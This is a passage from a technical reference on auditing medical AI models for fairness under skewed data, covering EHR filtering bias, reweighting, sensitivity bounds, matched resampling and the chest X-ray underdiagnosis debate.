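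The purpose-driven view seems most useful for an audit because it requires the auditor to state the question first. The auditor still needs to know how patients got into the data.

### How records become skewed

People enter hospital records by seeking care, receiving it and having it recorded. Each step can favor some groups. Researchers can add to this bias when they drop patients whose records look incomplete.

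*Biases in Race and Ethnicity Introduced by Filtering Electronic Health Records* (Acitores Cortina, Fatapour and colleagues, 2025) applied 19 common filters, one at a time, to the records of 11.9 million patients. The data came from Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles, Columbia University's medical center in New York, and two national research programs, All of Us in the United States and UK Biobank. Some filters required a recorded age and sex, a diagnosis or a prescription. Others required records spanning a minimum period, from one week to six years.

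| | Cedars-Sinai | Columbia | All of Us | UK Biobank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race unknown before filtering | 35.9% | 60.0% | 19.4% | 0.4% |
| Patients kept: at least one diagnosis | 41.3% | 72.4% | 88.7% | 93.0% |
| Patients kept: known address | 45.4% | 56.5% | 100% | 29.5% |
| Patients kept: records span one year | 43.0% | 57.3% | 0.9% | 44.1% |
| Patients kept: records span six years | 18.2% | 44.3% | 0.7% | 43.2% |

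At Cedars-Sinai, 16 of the 19 filters removed a significantly larger share of Black patients than of White patients. At Columbia, the filters affected American Indian and Alaska Native patients most, followed by Black patients. Most groups in All of Us followed a similar pattern, although many still lost significantly more patients than the White group. The time filters kept only tiny shares of All of Us participants. This probably reflects how the program stores dates, since nearly nine in ten participants had a diagnosis on record.

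With millions of patients, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant, so the count of 16 filters is weak evidence about the size of the effect. Suppose a filter keeps 45% of White patients and 40% of Black patients at Cedars-Sinai (invented rates). Black patients' share of the two groups combined would then fall only from 15.8% to 14.3%. The larger worry is that a filter for complete data may keep the sickest patients in one group and the best insured in another, because a full record can mean that a patient is very ill or has good access to care.

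Missing race codes shift the apparent proportions more. White patients make up 49.4% of everyone in the Cedars-Sinai data but 77.1% of those whose race is known. The true share would be 85.3% if all the patients of unknown race were White and 49.4% if none were. Acitores Cortina and colleagues found that filtering reduced the unknown-race group the most at both hospitals. These patients therefore tend to have sparse records, and an auditor who drops them excludes people who had less contact with the hospital.

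Incomplete records don't always belong to minority patients. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of electronic health records (EHR) data continuity*, compared hospital records from the OneFlorida+ research network with insurance claims, which list visits wherever they took place. For each patient, they averaged the share of outpatient visits and the share of hospital stays that the network's records had captured. They called continuity high if this average was at least 20%. Even by this low standard, only a quarter of the patients with type 2 diabetes had high continuity.

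The share of patients with high continuity was 19.5% among White patients, 34.5% among Black patients and 39.1% among Hispanic patients. Restricting the data to patients with high continuity would lower the White share from 60% to 47%, the opposite of what happened at Cedars-Sinai. Huang and colleagues suggest that this may be due to the network's links to claims from Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. Insurance explains part of the difference between the groups. In the same order, the shares were 33%, 42% and 50% among Medicaid patients, and 11%, 16% and 13% among patients with Medicare, which mainly covers people over 65. The paper's discussion describes patients with incomplete records as mostly from minorities, but in its own data 64% of them were White.

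Continuity also strongly affected the diabetes model. When Huang and colleagues trained it on high-continuity patients, its AUROC was 0.901 on other high-continuity patients but 0.569, little better than guessing, on low-continuity patients. The false-positive rates changed too.

| Patients tested | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| High continuity | 3.1% | 7.7% | 17.3% |
| Low continuity | 25.0% | 49.4% | 69.5% |

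With the same model, the gap between Black and White patients is 4.6 points in the first row and 24.4 points in the second, but the ratio falls from 2.5 to 2.0. An auditor who had only the high-continuity patients could weight them to any racial mix and would still find a gap of 4.6 points.

### Wrong proportions or wrong patients

Group weights correct the proportions of groups in a dataset. If the White and Black patients are each representative of their group but there are too many White patients, counting each Black patient more heavily corrects the overall average. The rates for each group were already correct and don't change. If the patients within a group are unrepresentative, group weights can't correct that group's rate, because every patient in the group gets the same weight.

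Suppose clinicians make errors in 5% of mild cases and 20% of severe cases, regardless of the patient's group. The groups differ only in the share of their recorded patients who are severely ill.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 50 | 20 |
| Severe cases | 50 | 80 |
| Error rate, mild cases | 5% | 5% |
| Error rate, severe cases | 20% | 20% |
| Error rate, all cases | 12.5% | 17% |

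The audit finds that group B's error rate is 4.5 points higher than group A's. Counting every group B patient five times leaves the group's error rate at 17%. But if the auditor counts each mild case in group B 2.5 times and each severe case 0.625 times, half of the group's weighted cases are severe, as in group A. Group B's error rate then falls to 12.5% and the gap disappears.

Whether the auditor should do this depends on facts that the table doesn't contain. Half of group B's patients in the area may be severely ill, as in group A, but most of the mildly ill ones may go to a clinic whose records are not in the dataset. The records would then need 80 mild cases to match the 80 severe ones, so 60 are missing. In that case, the 17% results from selection bias, and 12.5% is the better estimate for the area.

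Or perhaps 80% of group B's patients really are severely ill, because they have to wait longer for a first appointment. In that case, 17% is their actual error rate. The weighted comparison shows only whether clinicians make more errors with group B's patients than with equally ill patients from group A. They don't, but group B still suffers more errors because of unequal access to care. An auditor who reports only the weighted comparison would hide this.

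The severity scores could also be wrong. If clinicians tend to record group B's symptoms as milder than they are, weighting by recorded severity compares patients who are not equally ill.

Weighting also reduces precision. A common estimate of the effective sample size is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For group B this is 100²/156.25 = 64, so its 100 weighted patients give about as much precision as 64 unweighted ones. If the records contained no mild cases from group B, weighting could not make up for their absence. Matching test patients on severity, which the next section covers, has the same limitation.

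### Weighting when the reasons for selection are known

Inverse-probability weighting is the usual method when patients had unequal chances of entering the data. It gives each patient a weight of one divided by that chance. If severe cases in group B always enter the records and mild cases enter a quarter of the time, each mild case counts four times. Twenty recorded mild cases then count as 80, which restores the area's mix of severe and mild cases in group B.

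Weighting can work well when an institution has information about the people who did not join. *Inclusion bias affects common variant discovery and replication* examines a biobank at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), whose participants had to opt in. The odds of joining were 8.44 times as high for patients who received primary care at UCLA. The health system also had records on patients who did not join, so the researchers could estimate each patient's chance of joining and weight the participants accordingly. The weighted analysis confirmed 54% more of the known links between genes and diseases than the unweighted one. This is good evidence for the weights, but only when UCLA's patients are the target population, because the researchers had no records on people who never went to UCLA.

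The method fails when something unrecorded affects selection. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) uses simulated patients to study models that predict acute coronary syndrome, a group of conditions that includes heart attacks, from electrocardiograms. Such a model learns only from patients who get the test that would confirm the diagnosis. In the simulation, testing depended on the model's inputs and on a second factor. The model tended to rank lower-risk untested patients above higher-risk ones.

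Weights based on the model's inputs made no difference. When the weights used each patient's true chance of being tested, which depended partly on the second factor, the AUROC among untested patients rose to 0.638. The researchers knew this chance only because they had written the simulation. In a hospital, the second factor might be a doctor's hunch or a patient's insistence, and the auditor would have no record of it.

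### Why an accurate model can perform unequally in representative data

Even a dataset that matches its target population perfectly can produce performance gaps between groups that are hard to interpret. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) studies a model that is as good as possible, meaning that it gives each patient the true average risk for people with the same recorded information. The paper considers several ways in which groups can differ.

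| Setting | What differs between the groups | Invented example | Explains the gap, if the model does not use group membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Patients' traits, although the same traits carry the same risk | Group B is older | Traits |
| Outcome shift | The risk that goes with the same traits | Group B has an unrecorded exposure to pollution | Neither traits nor outcome |
| Label shift | How common the disease is, although its signs are the same | Group B has more heart attacks | Outcome |
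| Presentation shift | The signs of the disease | Heart attacks cause different symptoms in group B | Neither traits nor outcome |

They also studied combinations, in which groups differ in both traits and risks, or in both the frequency and the signs of a disease. Even the best possible model does not guarantee equal performance across groups in any of these settings. An auditor who treats every gap in sensitivity or accuracy as a flaw in the model will sometimes be wrong. The gap can still matter to patients, but retraining may not remove it.

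The severity example is a covariate shift, because a severe case carries the same risk of error in both groups. To test whether a trait explains a gap, Pfohl and colleagues take the whole population and weight it so that the trait is as common as in one group. They then compare the weighted result with that group's actual result:

Unexplained gap = group's result − weighted result for the whole population

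Each patient's weight is proportional to the chance that someone with the same trait belongs to the group. In the severity table, a mild case has a 20/70 chance of belonging to group B and a severe case has an 80/130 chance. The weighted population is 80% severe and has an error rate of 17%. Group B's actual error rate is also 17%, so severity explains the whole gap.

Now suppose clinicians make errors with 25% of group B's severe cases and 20% of group A's. Group B's overall error rate is 21% and the weighted population's is 19.5%, which leaves 1.5 points unexplained. Comparing a group with an overall average understates the gap between groups, and the result depends on their sizes. If group B made up 17% of patients, its unexplained gap would be 3.0 points and group A's would be −0.6 points. Weighting only group A to match group B's severity gives group A an error rate of 17%, which is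 4 points below group B's whatever the sizes of the groups. But such direct comparisons can require extreme weights when a trait is rare in one group, so Pfohl and colleagues prefer comparing each group with the whole population.

Tests on simulated data, with 50,000 people for training and 20,000 for testing in each setting, mostly matched the theory's predictions. Weighting by traits removed the gap under covariate shift, and also when the groups' traits overlapped so little that they nearly revealed group membership. Weighting by outcome removed it only under label shift, and only if the model did not use group membership. Adding group membership to the model generally improved its predictions, except under covariate shift, where the traits already carried all the useful information.

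The next analysis used census survey data from California, where the causes of the gaps are unknown. One model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, and the other whether a person with a low income had public health insurance. Differences in traits explained more of the racial gaps in the income model than in the insurance model, where they generally did not explain the gaps. Adding race and ethnicity to the insurance model improved its predictions for nearly every group. So people with similar recorded traits but different racial backgrounds seem to have different chances of having public insurance, though the analysis can't show why.

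A gap that a trait explains can still be harmful. Suppose a model does badly on severe cases because its training data contained few of them, and group B has a larger share of severely ill patients. The model's errors are equally common among severe cases in both groups, so weighting by severity removes the gap and the model appears to treat the groups alike. But better training data would help group B more. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison cannot separate the effects of poor training from the gaps that even an ideal model would leave. This is a serious limitation for audits of skewed data because under-representation is one cause of poor training.

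### When selection depends on the outcome

The hardest cases arise when people with the outcome are more or less likely to enter the records than similar people without it. Ravishankar, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Detection of Propagating Sampling Bias in Prediction Models*, separate this from ordinary over- or under-sampling. Their term, differential sampling bias, applies only if the link between traits and outcome in a group's data differs from the link in the population. They describe its size with a number, Δ, that multiplies the odds of the outcome. If the true risk is P, the risk in the data is:

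ΔP / (ΔP + 1 − P)

With a true risk of 20% and Δ = 2, the data show a risk of 33%.

Pfohl and colleagues simulated two versions of this problem. In the first, the data included 80% of people with the outcome and 40% of people without it, in both groups. Patients with a true risk of 20% then appear to have a risk of 33%. The model overestimates everyone's risk, but a given score corresponds to the same true risk in both groups.

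In the second version, the data include 80% of people without the outcome in both groups, but only 50% of those with it in the first group and 25% in the second. The true risk is 20% in both groups, but the recorded risk is 13.5% in the first and 7.2% in the second. A model trained on these data will underestimate the risk in both groups, and by more in the second. If the auditor's test data come from the same source, the model's predictions will match the recorded outcomes in both groups, and the model will appear well calibrated in the audit.

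Ravishankar and colleagues proved that an auditor can detect such a distortion with enough data, but they distorted only the training data. When a hospital splits one set of distorted records into training and test data, both are distorted.

No calculation on the records alone can solve this. For patients with the same recorded traits, the equation that Pfohl and colleagues use can be written as:

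True risk / risk in the data = chance of entering the data / chance of entering the data among those with the outcome

In the second group of the last example, 69% of all patients with a 20% risk enter the data, but only 25% of those who have the outcome do. Multiplying the 7.2% risk in the records by the ratio of these percentages, 2.76, recovers the true risk of about 20%. But the auditor can't calculate either percentage without knowing how many people are missing from the records and how many of them had the outcome. The records don't contain this information, and they would be identical at a hospital with no selection and a true risk of 7.2%. The auditor has to get it from elsewhere or assume it, and has to do the same for group comparisons, weighted comparisons and tests of calibration.

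Selection is less damaging when it depends only on the recorded traits or on group membership. The best possible model that uses both still gives correct risks in the target population, but its average performance can change because the mix of easy and hard cases changes.

### Sensitivity analysis

An auditor who is unsure how patients entered the data can use a sensitivity analysis to calculate how far the result could move under different assumptions. In the general procedure set out by Fawkes and colleagues, the auditor draws a diagram of how the data differ from the target population, chooses a number for the size of that difference, such as the share of people missing from the data, and adds any facts known from other sources. A computer then searches for the highest and lowest values of the fairness measure that are consistent with these inputs.

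An auditor can calculate simple bounds on the error rates by hand. In the severity example, the audit found error rates of 12.5% for group A and 17% for group B. Suppose 5% of each group's patients are missing from the records. If clinicians made no errors with the missing patients in group A, the group's true error rate is 0.95 × 12.5% = 11.9%. If they made errors with all of them, it is 16.9%. The same calculation gives a range of 16.2% to 21.2% for group B. The gap could therefore be anything from 9.3 points against group B to 0.7 points against group A, so the auditor cannot be certain which group is disadvantaged.

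The extremes are implausible, and they can be ruled out by assuming that the error rate among missing patients lies between 5% (the rate for mild cases) and 20% (the rate for severe cases). The gap is then between 3.5 and 5.0 points. Almost all of the narrowing comes from that assumption, so readers need to see the range both with and without it. Fawkes and colleagues likewise recommend starting with as few assumptions as possible and adding others one at a time to find out which ones most affect the result.

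They applied the procedure to 14 datasets that fairness researchers often use, from fields such as lending and criminal justice, and judged that 85% of them had selection bias. Small amounts of bias were often enough to make a fairness result uninformative. In one dataset, if 5% of people were missing and 5% of outcomes were wrong, a model trained to have equal error rates could have the largest possible disparity. Demographic parity, which ignores outcomes, was the most robust measure. The least robust was predictive parity, which compares the share of flagged people who turn out to have the outcome. These results are worst cases that an audit can't rule out, and the actual error may be much smaller.

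*A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (Liu, Wang and Altman, 2026) narrows the range by using partial information about the target population. A census or registry may list everyone's age and income but give only averages for other traits, such as disability. The method weights the records to match the population on the traits listed for everyone. For the other traits that affect selection, it assumes the worst mix of patients.

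In the severity example, if an auditor knew nothing about the share of group B's patients in the area who are severely ill, the upper limit on the group's error rate would be 20%, the rate for severe cases. Knowing that at most 60% are severely ill would lower the limit to 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 20% = 14%, which is below the 17% in the unweighted records.

Liu, Wang and Altman tested the method on simulated data, on All of Us records with artificial selection, and on real selection in MIMIC-IV. The limits were generally close to the true error. The method assumes that the hospital recorded every trait that affects selection, even if the census did not. It also assumes that every kind of patient in the population appears somewhere in the data. If patients stay away because they distrust the hospital, and no one has recorded that distrust, the true error could exceed the limit.

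## What do equal-sized and matched subsamples correct, and what do they lose?

Unlike weighting, subsampling discards records. Andrews and colleagues used the simplest form, drawing 500 records from each group. After this, White patients no longer ranked as the worst treated. The credibility of the new ranking depends on why it changed.

### Why a random draw should not change the order

If every patient in a group is equally likely to enter the sample, the sample's expected rate equals the group's rate. For example, if 20% of a group's patients are above a cutoff, a random sample of 500 patients from that group will include 100 above the cutoff on average, whether the group has 2,000 members or 20,000.

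When a ranking reverses in an equal-sized sample, the original measure may have depended on group size, as totals, shared cutoffs and comparisons with the overall average do, or the reversal may be due to chance. The auditor can check by calculating each group's rate on all the data, using the same cutoff as in the sample. If these rates rank the groups in the same order as the sample did, the original measure probably depended on group size. If they match the original ranking instead, the reversal was probably due to chance. For the hospital notes, the group averages across all patients rank Black women worst and Asian men best, as the samples did, which suggests that the original measure depended on group size.

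This check assumes that the auditor samples patients. Sampling notes or images favors patients who have many of them. Suppose 90 patients have one note each, and 9 of these patients are above the cutoff. Another 10 patients with long stays have ten notes each, and 5 of these patients are above the cutoff. Then 14% of patients are above the cutoff, but they account for 31% of the notes, so a random sample of notes would more than double the apparent rate.

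### How often does a single draw get the ranking wrong?

Suppose clinicians mistreat 20% of patients in group A, 21% in group B and 22% in group C, and each group has many thousands of patients. In a single draw of 500 patients from each group, group C has only about a 57% chance of ranking as the worst treated. Group B has a 29% chance, and group A, which is treated best, has a 14% chance. An auditor who repeats the draw 1,000 times and reports how often each group ranks worst will see how much the ranking varies between draws.

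Repeated draws can also make a small group's rate look more certain than it is. The next table gives errors in percentage points for four of the groups from the hospital notes, assuming a rate of 20% in each.

| Group | Patients | Standard error, all patients | Standard error, 500 patients | Typical variation between repeated draws of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 20,317 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
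| Black women | 2,522 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Latina women | 662 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Asian women | 512 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.3 |

Any two draws of 500 from the 512 Asian women contain almost the same people, so the rate barely changes between draws. But it is still off by about 1.8 points as an estimate for similar patients outside the dataset. The bootstrap avoids this problem and uses all the patients. The auditor repeatedly resamples each group with replacement, at its original size, and counts how often each group ranks last.

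### What equal sizes cost

Drawing 500 patients from each of the eight groups would discard 91% of the patients in the audit's table. The standard error for White men would rise about sixfold, from 0.3 to 1.8 points. The estimate for Asian women would not become more precise, because the dataset has only 512 of them.

Comparisons between two large groups lose the most precision. The standard error of the difference between White men and Black women rises from 0.8 points with all the patients to 2.5 points with 500 from each group. A gap then has to reach about 5 points, instead of 2, before it clearly exceeds what chance would produce.

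Equal sizes help a ranking in one way, by giving every group the same sampling error, so small groups are no longer more likely than large ones to land at the top or bottom by chance. But this makes the large groups' estimates less precise. With eight groups of 500 that all have a true rate of 20%, chance alone would still produce an average gap of about 5 percentage points between the highest and lowest observed rates.

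Group rates do not grow with group size, so there is little reason to accept this loss when comparing them. Equal sizes are easier to justify when the measure is biased in small samples, as expected calibration error was in Ricci Lara and colleagues' study of skin lesions.

### When should the test set be balanced on the outcome too?

Groups of equal size can still differ in how many patients have the outcome. Kehrenberg, Chen and Quadrianto (2020), in *Tuning Fairness by Balancing Target Labels*, removed this difference from their test data for one fairness criterion and left it in for another. They used census incomes and rearrest records, but the reasoning also applies to medicine.

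Demographic parity requires a model to flag the same share of each group. If 20% of group A and 25% of group B deteriorate, a model that predicts perfectly will violate demographic parity, and any model that satisfies it must make mistakes. Kehrenberg and colleagues argue that anyone who wants demographic parity regards the unequal outcomes as a defect, so it makes no sense to test a model on data with the same defect. They discarded test records until each group made up half of the people with the outcome and half of those without it.

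Equality of opportunity requires equal sensitivity across groups. A perfect model meets this requirement on any dataset, so Kehrenberg and colleagues did not balance the test data for this criterion.

Among the 120 invented patients from the start of this reference, group B has 5 who deteriorated and 15 who did not. Balancing keeps all 20 and draws the same number of each from group A, which discards 80 of group A's 100 patients. The figures for the balanced sample are averages over many draws.

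| | Group A, all | Group A, balanced | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Deteriorated | 20% | 25% | 25% |
| Flagged | 24% | 27.5% | 30% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Share of flagged patients who deteriorated | 67% | 73% | 50% |

The gap in flags shrinks from 6 points to 2.5, because part of it came from the difference in how many patients deteriorated. The gaps in sensitivity and false-positive rate stay the same, because each rate uses only patients with the same outcome. The gap in the last row widens from 17 points to 23. An auditor who reports results from a balanced test set should therefore say which measures the balancing affects.

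Whether the balanced figure is better depends on why the outcomes differ. If group B's patients are in fact sicker, the 6-point gap correctly describes who gets extra nurse visits, while the 2.5-point gap describes a hypothetical ward where both groups are equally sick. Kehrenberg and colleagues had in mind outcomes that people have reason to distrust, such as past hiring decisions. In a hospital, there is more reason to distrust a recorded diagnosis than a recorded death. But even for diagnoses, balancing equalizes only what clinicians recorded. If they missed more disease in group B, the missed cases remain in the test set as healthy patients.

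### Did chest X-ray models miss more disease in under-served groups?

Matched resampling goes further and makes groups alike in traits such as age. Its best-known test came out of a dispute about chest X-rays.

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained neural networks on three public collections of chest X-rays: MIMIC-CXR (371,858 images), from the same Boston hospital as the other MIMIC databases; CheXpert (223,648), from Stanford; and ChestX-ray14 (112,120), from the US National Institutes of Health. They also trained a model on all three combined.

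The paper focuses on the label "no finding", which means that an image shows none of the listed diseases. A false positive for this label is an ill patient whom the model calls healthy, so the false-positive rate is the share of ill patients whom the model misses. The paper calls this underdiagnosis. The cutoff for assigning the label was the same for every group.

Only the MIMIC-CXR analysis included race. About 68% of those images were of White patients, 19% of Black patients, 6% of Hispanic patients and 3% of Asian patients. The model missed disease more often in Black and Hispanic patients than in White patients. It also missed disease more often in women, patients under 20 and patients with Medicaid. The rate was even higher for some combinations of these groups, and it was higher in Hispanic women than in White women. In ChestX-ray14, the rates were instead highest in men and in people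 over 80, though the test set had only 37 usable images for estimating the rate in the oldest group.

The groups with more missed disease had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues reasoned that a model that was just less reliable for a group would make more errors of both kinds, so they concluded that the model was selectively calling these patients healthy. That is a fair description of its behavior at the chosen cutoff, but the same pattern appears whenever one group's scores are higher overall than another's, even if the model separates ill from healthy patients equally well in both.

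The paper's confidence intervals appear to come from training the model five times and testing it each time on the same patients. If so, they show how much the results varied between training runs, but not how much the results would change with different patients.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues acknowledged that their labels were imperfect. Software had extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and no one had checked whether it worked equally well for every group. The radiologists could also have missed diagnoses.

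### Could the test data have produced the gap?

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) replied in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* that the study could not separate bias in the model from bias in the data. They pointed to differences between the groups in age, in how common each disease was, and possibly in how accurately doctors had labelled the images. Among women over 40 in CheXpert, 7% of White patients and 9% of Black patients had "no finding". Among women under 40, the shares were 15% and 21%. They argued that with differences this large, a single cutoff should be expected to give different error rates across the groups.

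Differences in the mix of diseases can alone create a gap between groups, as the mix of mild and severe cases did in the earlier example of clinicians' errors. This may have contributed to Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues' original result, because some diseases were harder for the model to detect. They found that the patients the model missed were more likely than other ill patients to have lung lesions and less likely to have pleural effusions (fluid around the lungs).

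Bernhardt and colleagues considered wrong labels a more serious problem. Suppose group B has 100 ill patients and 100 healthy ones, and doctors recorded disease in only 80 of the ill. A model that copies the doctors exactly will miss 20 ill patients but look perfect, while a model that finds all 100 will seem to raise 20 false alarms. Since the training and test images came from one random split, the test labels would contain the same kinds of errors as the training labels. An auditor who assumes that the test labels are correct must therefore assume the same of the training labels, which would mean the model had no biased labels to learn from.

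This is a strong argument against trusting the size of the gap, but it explains the gap's direction less well. In the example, the better model appears to raise too many false alarms in group B, whereas Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found fewer false alarms and more missed disease in under-served groups. Detecting cases that doctors missed would not by itself produce that pattern.

In a second critique, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, Mukherjee, Shen and colleagues (2022) argued that researchers should rule out other differences between patients before attributing a gap to group membership. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues replied to both critiques the same year. In their original paper, they had already argued that if a model misses more disease in Black patients because the disease is less common among them, those patients are still at a disadvantage,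 so equal rates of missed disease remain desirable.

Bernhardt and colleagues claimed that the experiment could not show whether the models were fair.

### Resampling the X-rays by race, age and disease

The three critics and a fourth colleague then ran their own test in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023). They used 127,118 images from CheXpert and 183,207 from MIMIC-CXR, all from White, Asian or Black patients. Black patients were on average 5 to 8 years younger than the other two groups in CheXpert and 2 to 5 years younger in MIMIC-CXR. In MIMIC-CXR, 38% of Black patients' images had "no finding", compared with 29% of White patients' images.

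Glocker and colleagues trained a model on each dataset and chose a single cutoff that gave an overall false-positive rate of 20%. They tested each model on the original test set and on a resampled one, for which they drew images with replacement so that the three racial groups were equal in size and matched in age and disease prevalence.

The table shows the share of cases the models missed. For "no finding", a missed case is a patient with any disease whom the model labeled healthy. For pleural effusion, it is an effusion the model did not flag.

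| Dataset and label | White, original | Black, original | White, resampled | Black, resampled | Gap, original → resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, "no finding" | 20% | 23% | 20% | 20% | 3 → 0 points |
| MIMIC-CXR, "no finding" | 19% | 25% | 20% | 21% | 6 → 1 points |
| CheXpert, effusion | 23% | 29% | 22% | 28% | 6 → 6 points |
| MIMIC-CXR, effusion | 16% | 21% | 15% | 20% | 5 → 5 points |

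Matching removed nearly all of the gap for "no finding", the label at the center of the dispute, but none of the gap for effusion. Glocker and colleagues concluded that differences between the patients had probably caused the "no finding" gap, and that the models really were worse at detecting effusions in Black patients.

The CheXpert results support the second conclusion better than the MIMIC-CXR results do. On the resampled CheXpert images, the AUROC for effusion was 0.85 for Black patients and 0.87 for White patients. On MIMIC-CXR, it was 0.90 for Black patients and 0.89 for White patients, so the model ranked Black patients' images at least as well. It missed effusions more often in Black patients but also gave fewer false alarms (16% against 22% for White patients), which suggests that the cutoff was too high for Black patients, not that the model couldn't recognize effusion in them.

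Glocker and colleagues also tested each model on the other hospital's images, and the gaps for "no finding" hardly changed. On MIMIC-CXR, for example, the model trained at Stanford missed disease in 19% of White patients and 25% of Black patients, the same as the model trained in Boston. The researchers took this as a sign that the gaps came from the test patients. The result fits that explanation, but both models could also have learned the same bias, because the two hospitals' labels came from the same kind of software.

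The resampled results look more precise than they are. For Black patients in CheXpert, the interval for the share of "no finding" images correctly labelled ran from 80% to 88% before resampling, based on 312 images, and from 80% to 82% after. An interval that narrow would normally require thousands of different images. Drawing with replacement copies images, and the interval seems to have been calculated as if each copy were a new image. Matching can't add information about a small group, and it usually removes some, because the result depends on the few patients who fit the target mix.

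Glocker and colleagues also seem to have reset the cutoff for each resampled test set, since the three groups' false-positive rates average 20% in all four. Resetting the cutoff would change the groups' error rates more than the gaps between them.

Matched and unmatched miss rates measure different things. At the Boston hospital, the model missed disease in 25% of ill Black patients and 19% of ill White patients. Those are the rates among the hospital's actual patients, and matching does not reduce the number of missed cases. The matched rates, 21% and 20%, suggest that the model would miss disease about equally often in Black and White patients of similar age and with similar rates of disease.

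Glocker and colleagues accept much of this. They write that more false "no finding" results in one group would have important clinical consequences, whatever the cause. They also concede that resampling cannot correct wrong labels and that experts would have to reread the images to do so. They say they do not know why the effusion gap persists.

### What newer studies add

Sutariya and Petersen used a different kind of balanced test set in *meval* (2025), a software toolbox for comparing a model's performance across groups. To build the 1,757-image set, they kept one MIMIC-CXR image per patient and drew 35 positive images for each of 11 labels from each of five racial groups, or all available images if a group had fewer. The groups still differed significantly in how often the model classified ill patients as healthy, but not in AUROC. The mix of diseases probably does not explain this gap,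 because each group had similar numbers of each disease. Age might, because the groups were not matched on it. Limiting each group to 35 positive images per label also makes the estimates for each label less precise. With 35 cases, a sensitivity of 80% has a standard error of 6.8 percentage points.

*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested a newer kind of model, which learns from X-rays paired with radiologists' reports instead of from disease labels. Even without training on labels that may contain errors, the model missed disease more often in women, Black patients and adults aged 18 to 40 on MIMIC-CXR. Among women, the rate of missed disease differed by about 20 points between those aged 18 to 40 and those over 80.

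Yang and colleagues did not match the patients in these comparisons, and they report that disease prevalence differed between the groups, so Bernhardt and colleagues' objection applies here too. But they added a useful control. The model and three radiologists assessed the same 666 CheXpert images, with other radiologists' readings as the standard, so any difference in age or illness between the groups was the same for the model and the radiologists. The model's gaps were larger than the radiologists' for all three conditions in the main comparison, so the mix of patients is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

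This control relies on few images. Black patients make up about 5% of the CheXpert images in the study, which would mean roughly 36 of the 666, and even fewer with any one condition. Some of the paper's intervals also look far too narrow. Based on 102 images from a Spanish dataset, it reports a gap of 24.1 points between women and men for "multiple nodules", with an interval from 22.5 to 26.0. With about 50 images of each sex, the usual interval would be at least 20 points wide.

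The broadest evidence comes from Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues' *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (August 2026). They tested 117 chest X-ray models, one for each combination of nine image-processing networks and 13 findings. To measure how much the results varied by chance, they resampled patients 1,000 times, keeping all of each patient's images together.

They also analysed each hospital separately. Pooling the data can make a difference between hospitals look like a difference between races. In their chest X-ray test data, all 552 Hispanic patients came from the Boston hospital, and 1,082 of the 1,407 Asian patients came from Stanford.

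Within each hospital, none of the 117 models showed a statistically significant racial difference in AUROC. The false-positive rate, here the rate of false alarms for a particular finding, differed significantly in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other. The median differences were 12 and 6 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding. Groups with the fewest false alarms also tended to have the lowest sensitivity. AUROC may still differ by race without reaching significance, but the contrast between the AUROC and false-positive results appears in so many models that it is hard to attribute to chance or to one unusual network.

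These results help reconcile the two sides' findings. Error rates differ by race at a shared cutoff, as Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues reported, and the models mostly rank patients about equally well in each group, as Glocker and colleagues found. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest that hospitals examine the cutoff for each group before retraining a model, but did not test whether changing the cutoff works.

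Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had already listed reasons to be wary of separate cutoffs for each group. Small groups have too few patients to set a cutoff reliably, defining groups by several traits multiplies the number of cutoffs, and people do not always fit clear racial categories. A cutoff can instead depend on how the X-ray was taken. Lotfinia and colleagues cite a study by Lotter that set cutoffs by X-ray view and narrowed the racial gap in missed disease.

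## Does balancing the training data change which groups a model serves worst?

Changing the training data changes the model, unlike resampling the test data. A developer who learns that a model works poorly for a small group may add records from that group, or remove some from other groups, and retrain the model. In experiments, this has narrowed some performance gaps, barely changed others, and occasionally harmed the group it was meant to help.

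### When a group's share of the training data matters

Suppose that for each one-unit increase in a blood test result, the risk of death rises by 2 percentage points in group A and 4 in group B, and both groups have the same spread of test results. A model that fits one straight line to everyone's data will average the two slopes, weighted by each group's share of the data.

| Group A's share of training data | Fitted slope | Error in group A | Error in group B |
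|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.2 | +0.2 | −1.8 |
| 50% | 3.0 | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| 10% | 3.8 | +1.8 | −0.2 |

When trained mostly on group A patients, the model badly underestimates how fast risk rises in group B. Balancing the training data moves some of that error to group A, but the two groups' errors still add up to 2 points per unit.

The mix of groups in the training data matters much less if risk rises at the same rate in both groups, because the rate a model learns from group A's records also applies to group B. If the rates differ, a model that can learn a separate slope for each group can still fit both at any mix, as long as each group has enough records. Such a model needs each patient's group as an input, or other features that reveal it.

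The Framingham Heart Study began in 1948 with an almost entirely White cohort. Borza, Estornell and colleagues (2024) recount in *Dataset Representativeness and Downstream Task Fairness* that its risk formula gave inaccurate predictions for other racial groups. When researchers kept the same risk factors but estimated their weights from racially diverse cohorts, the predictions worked about equally well across groups.

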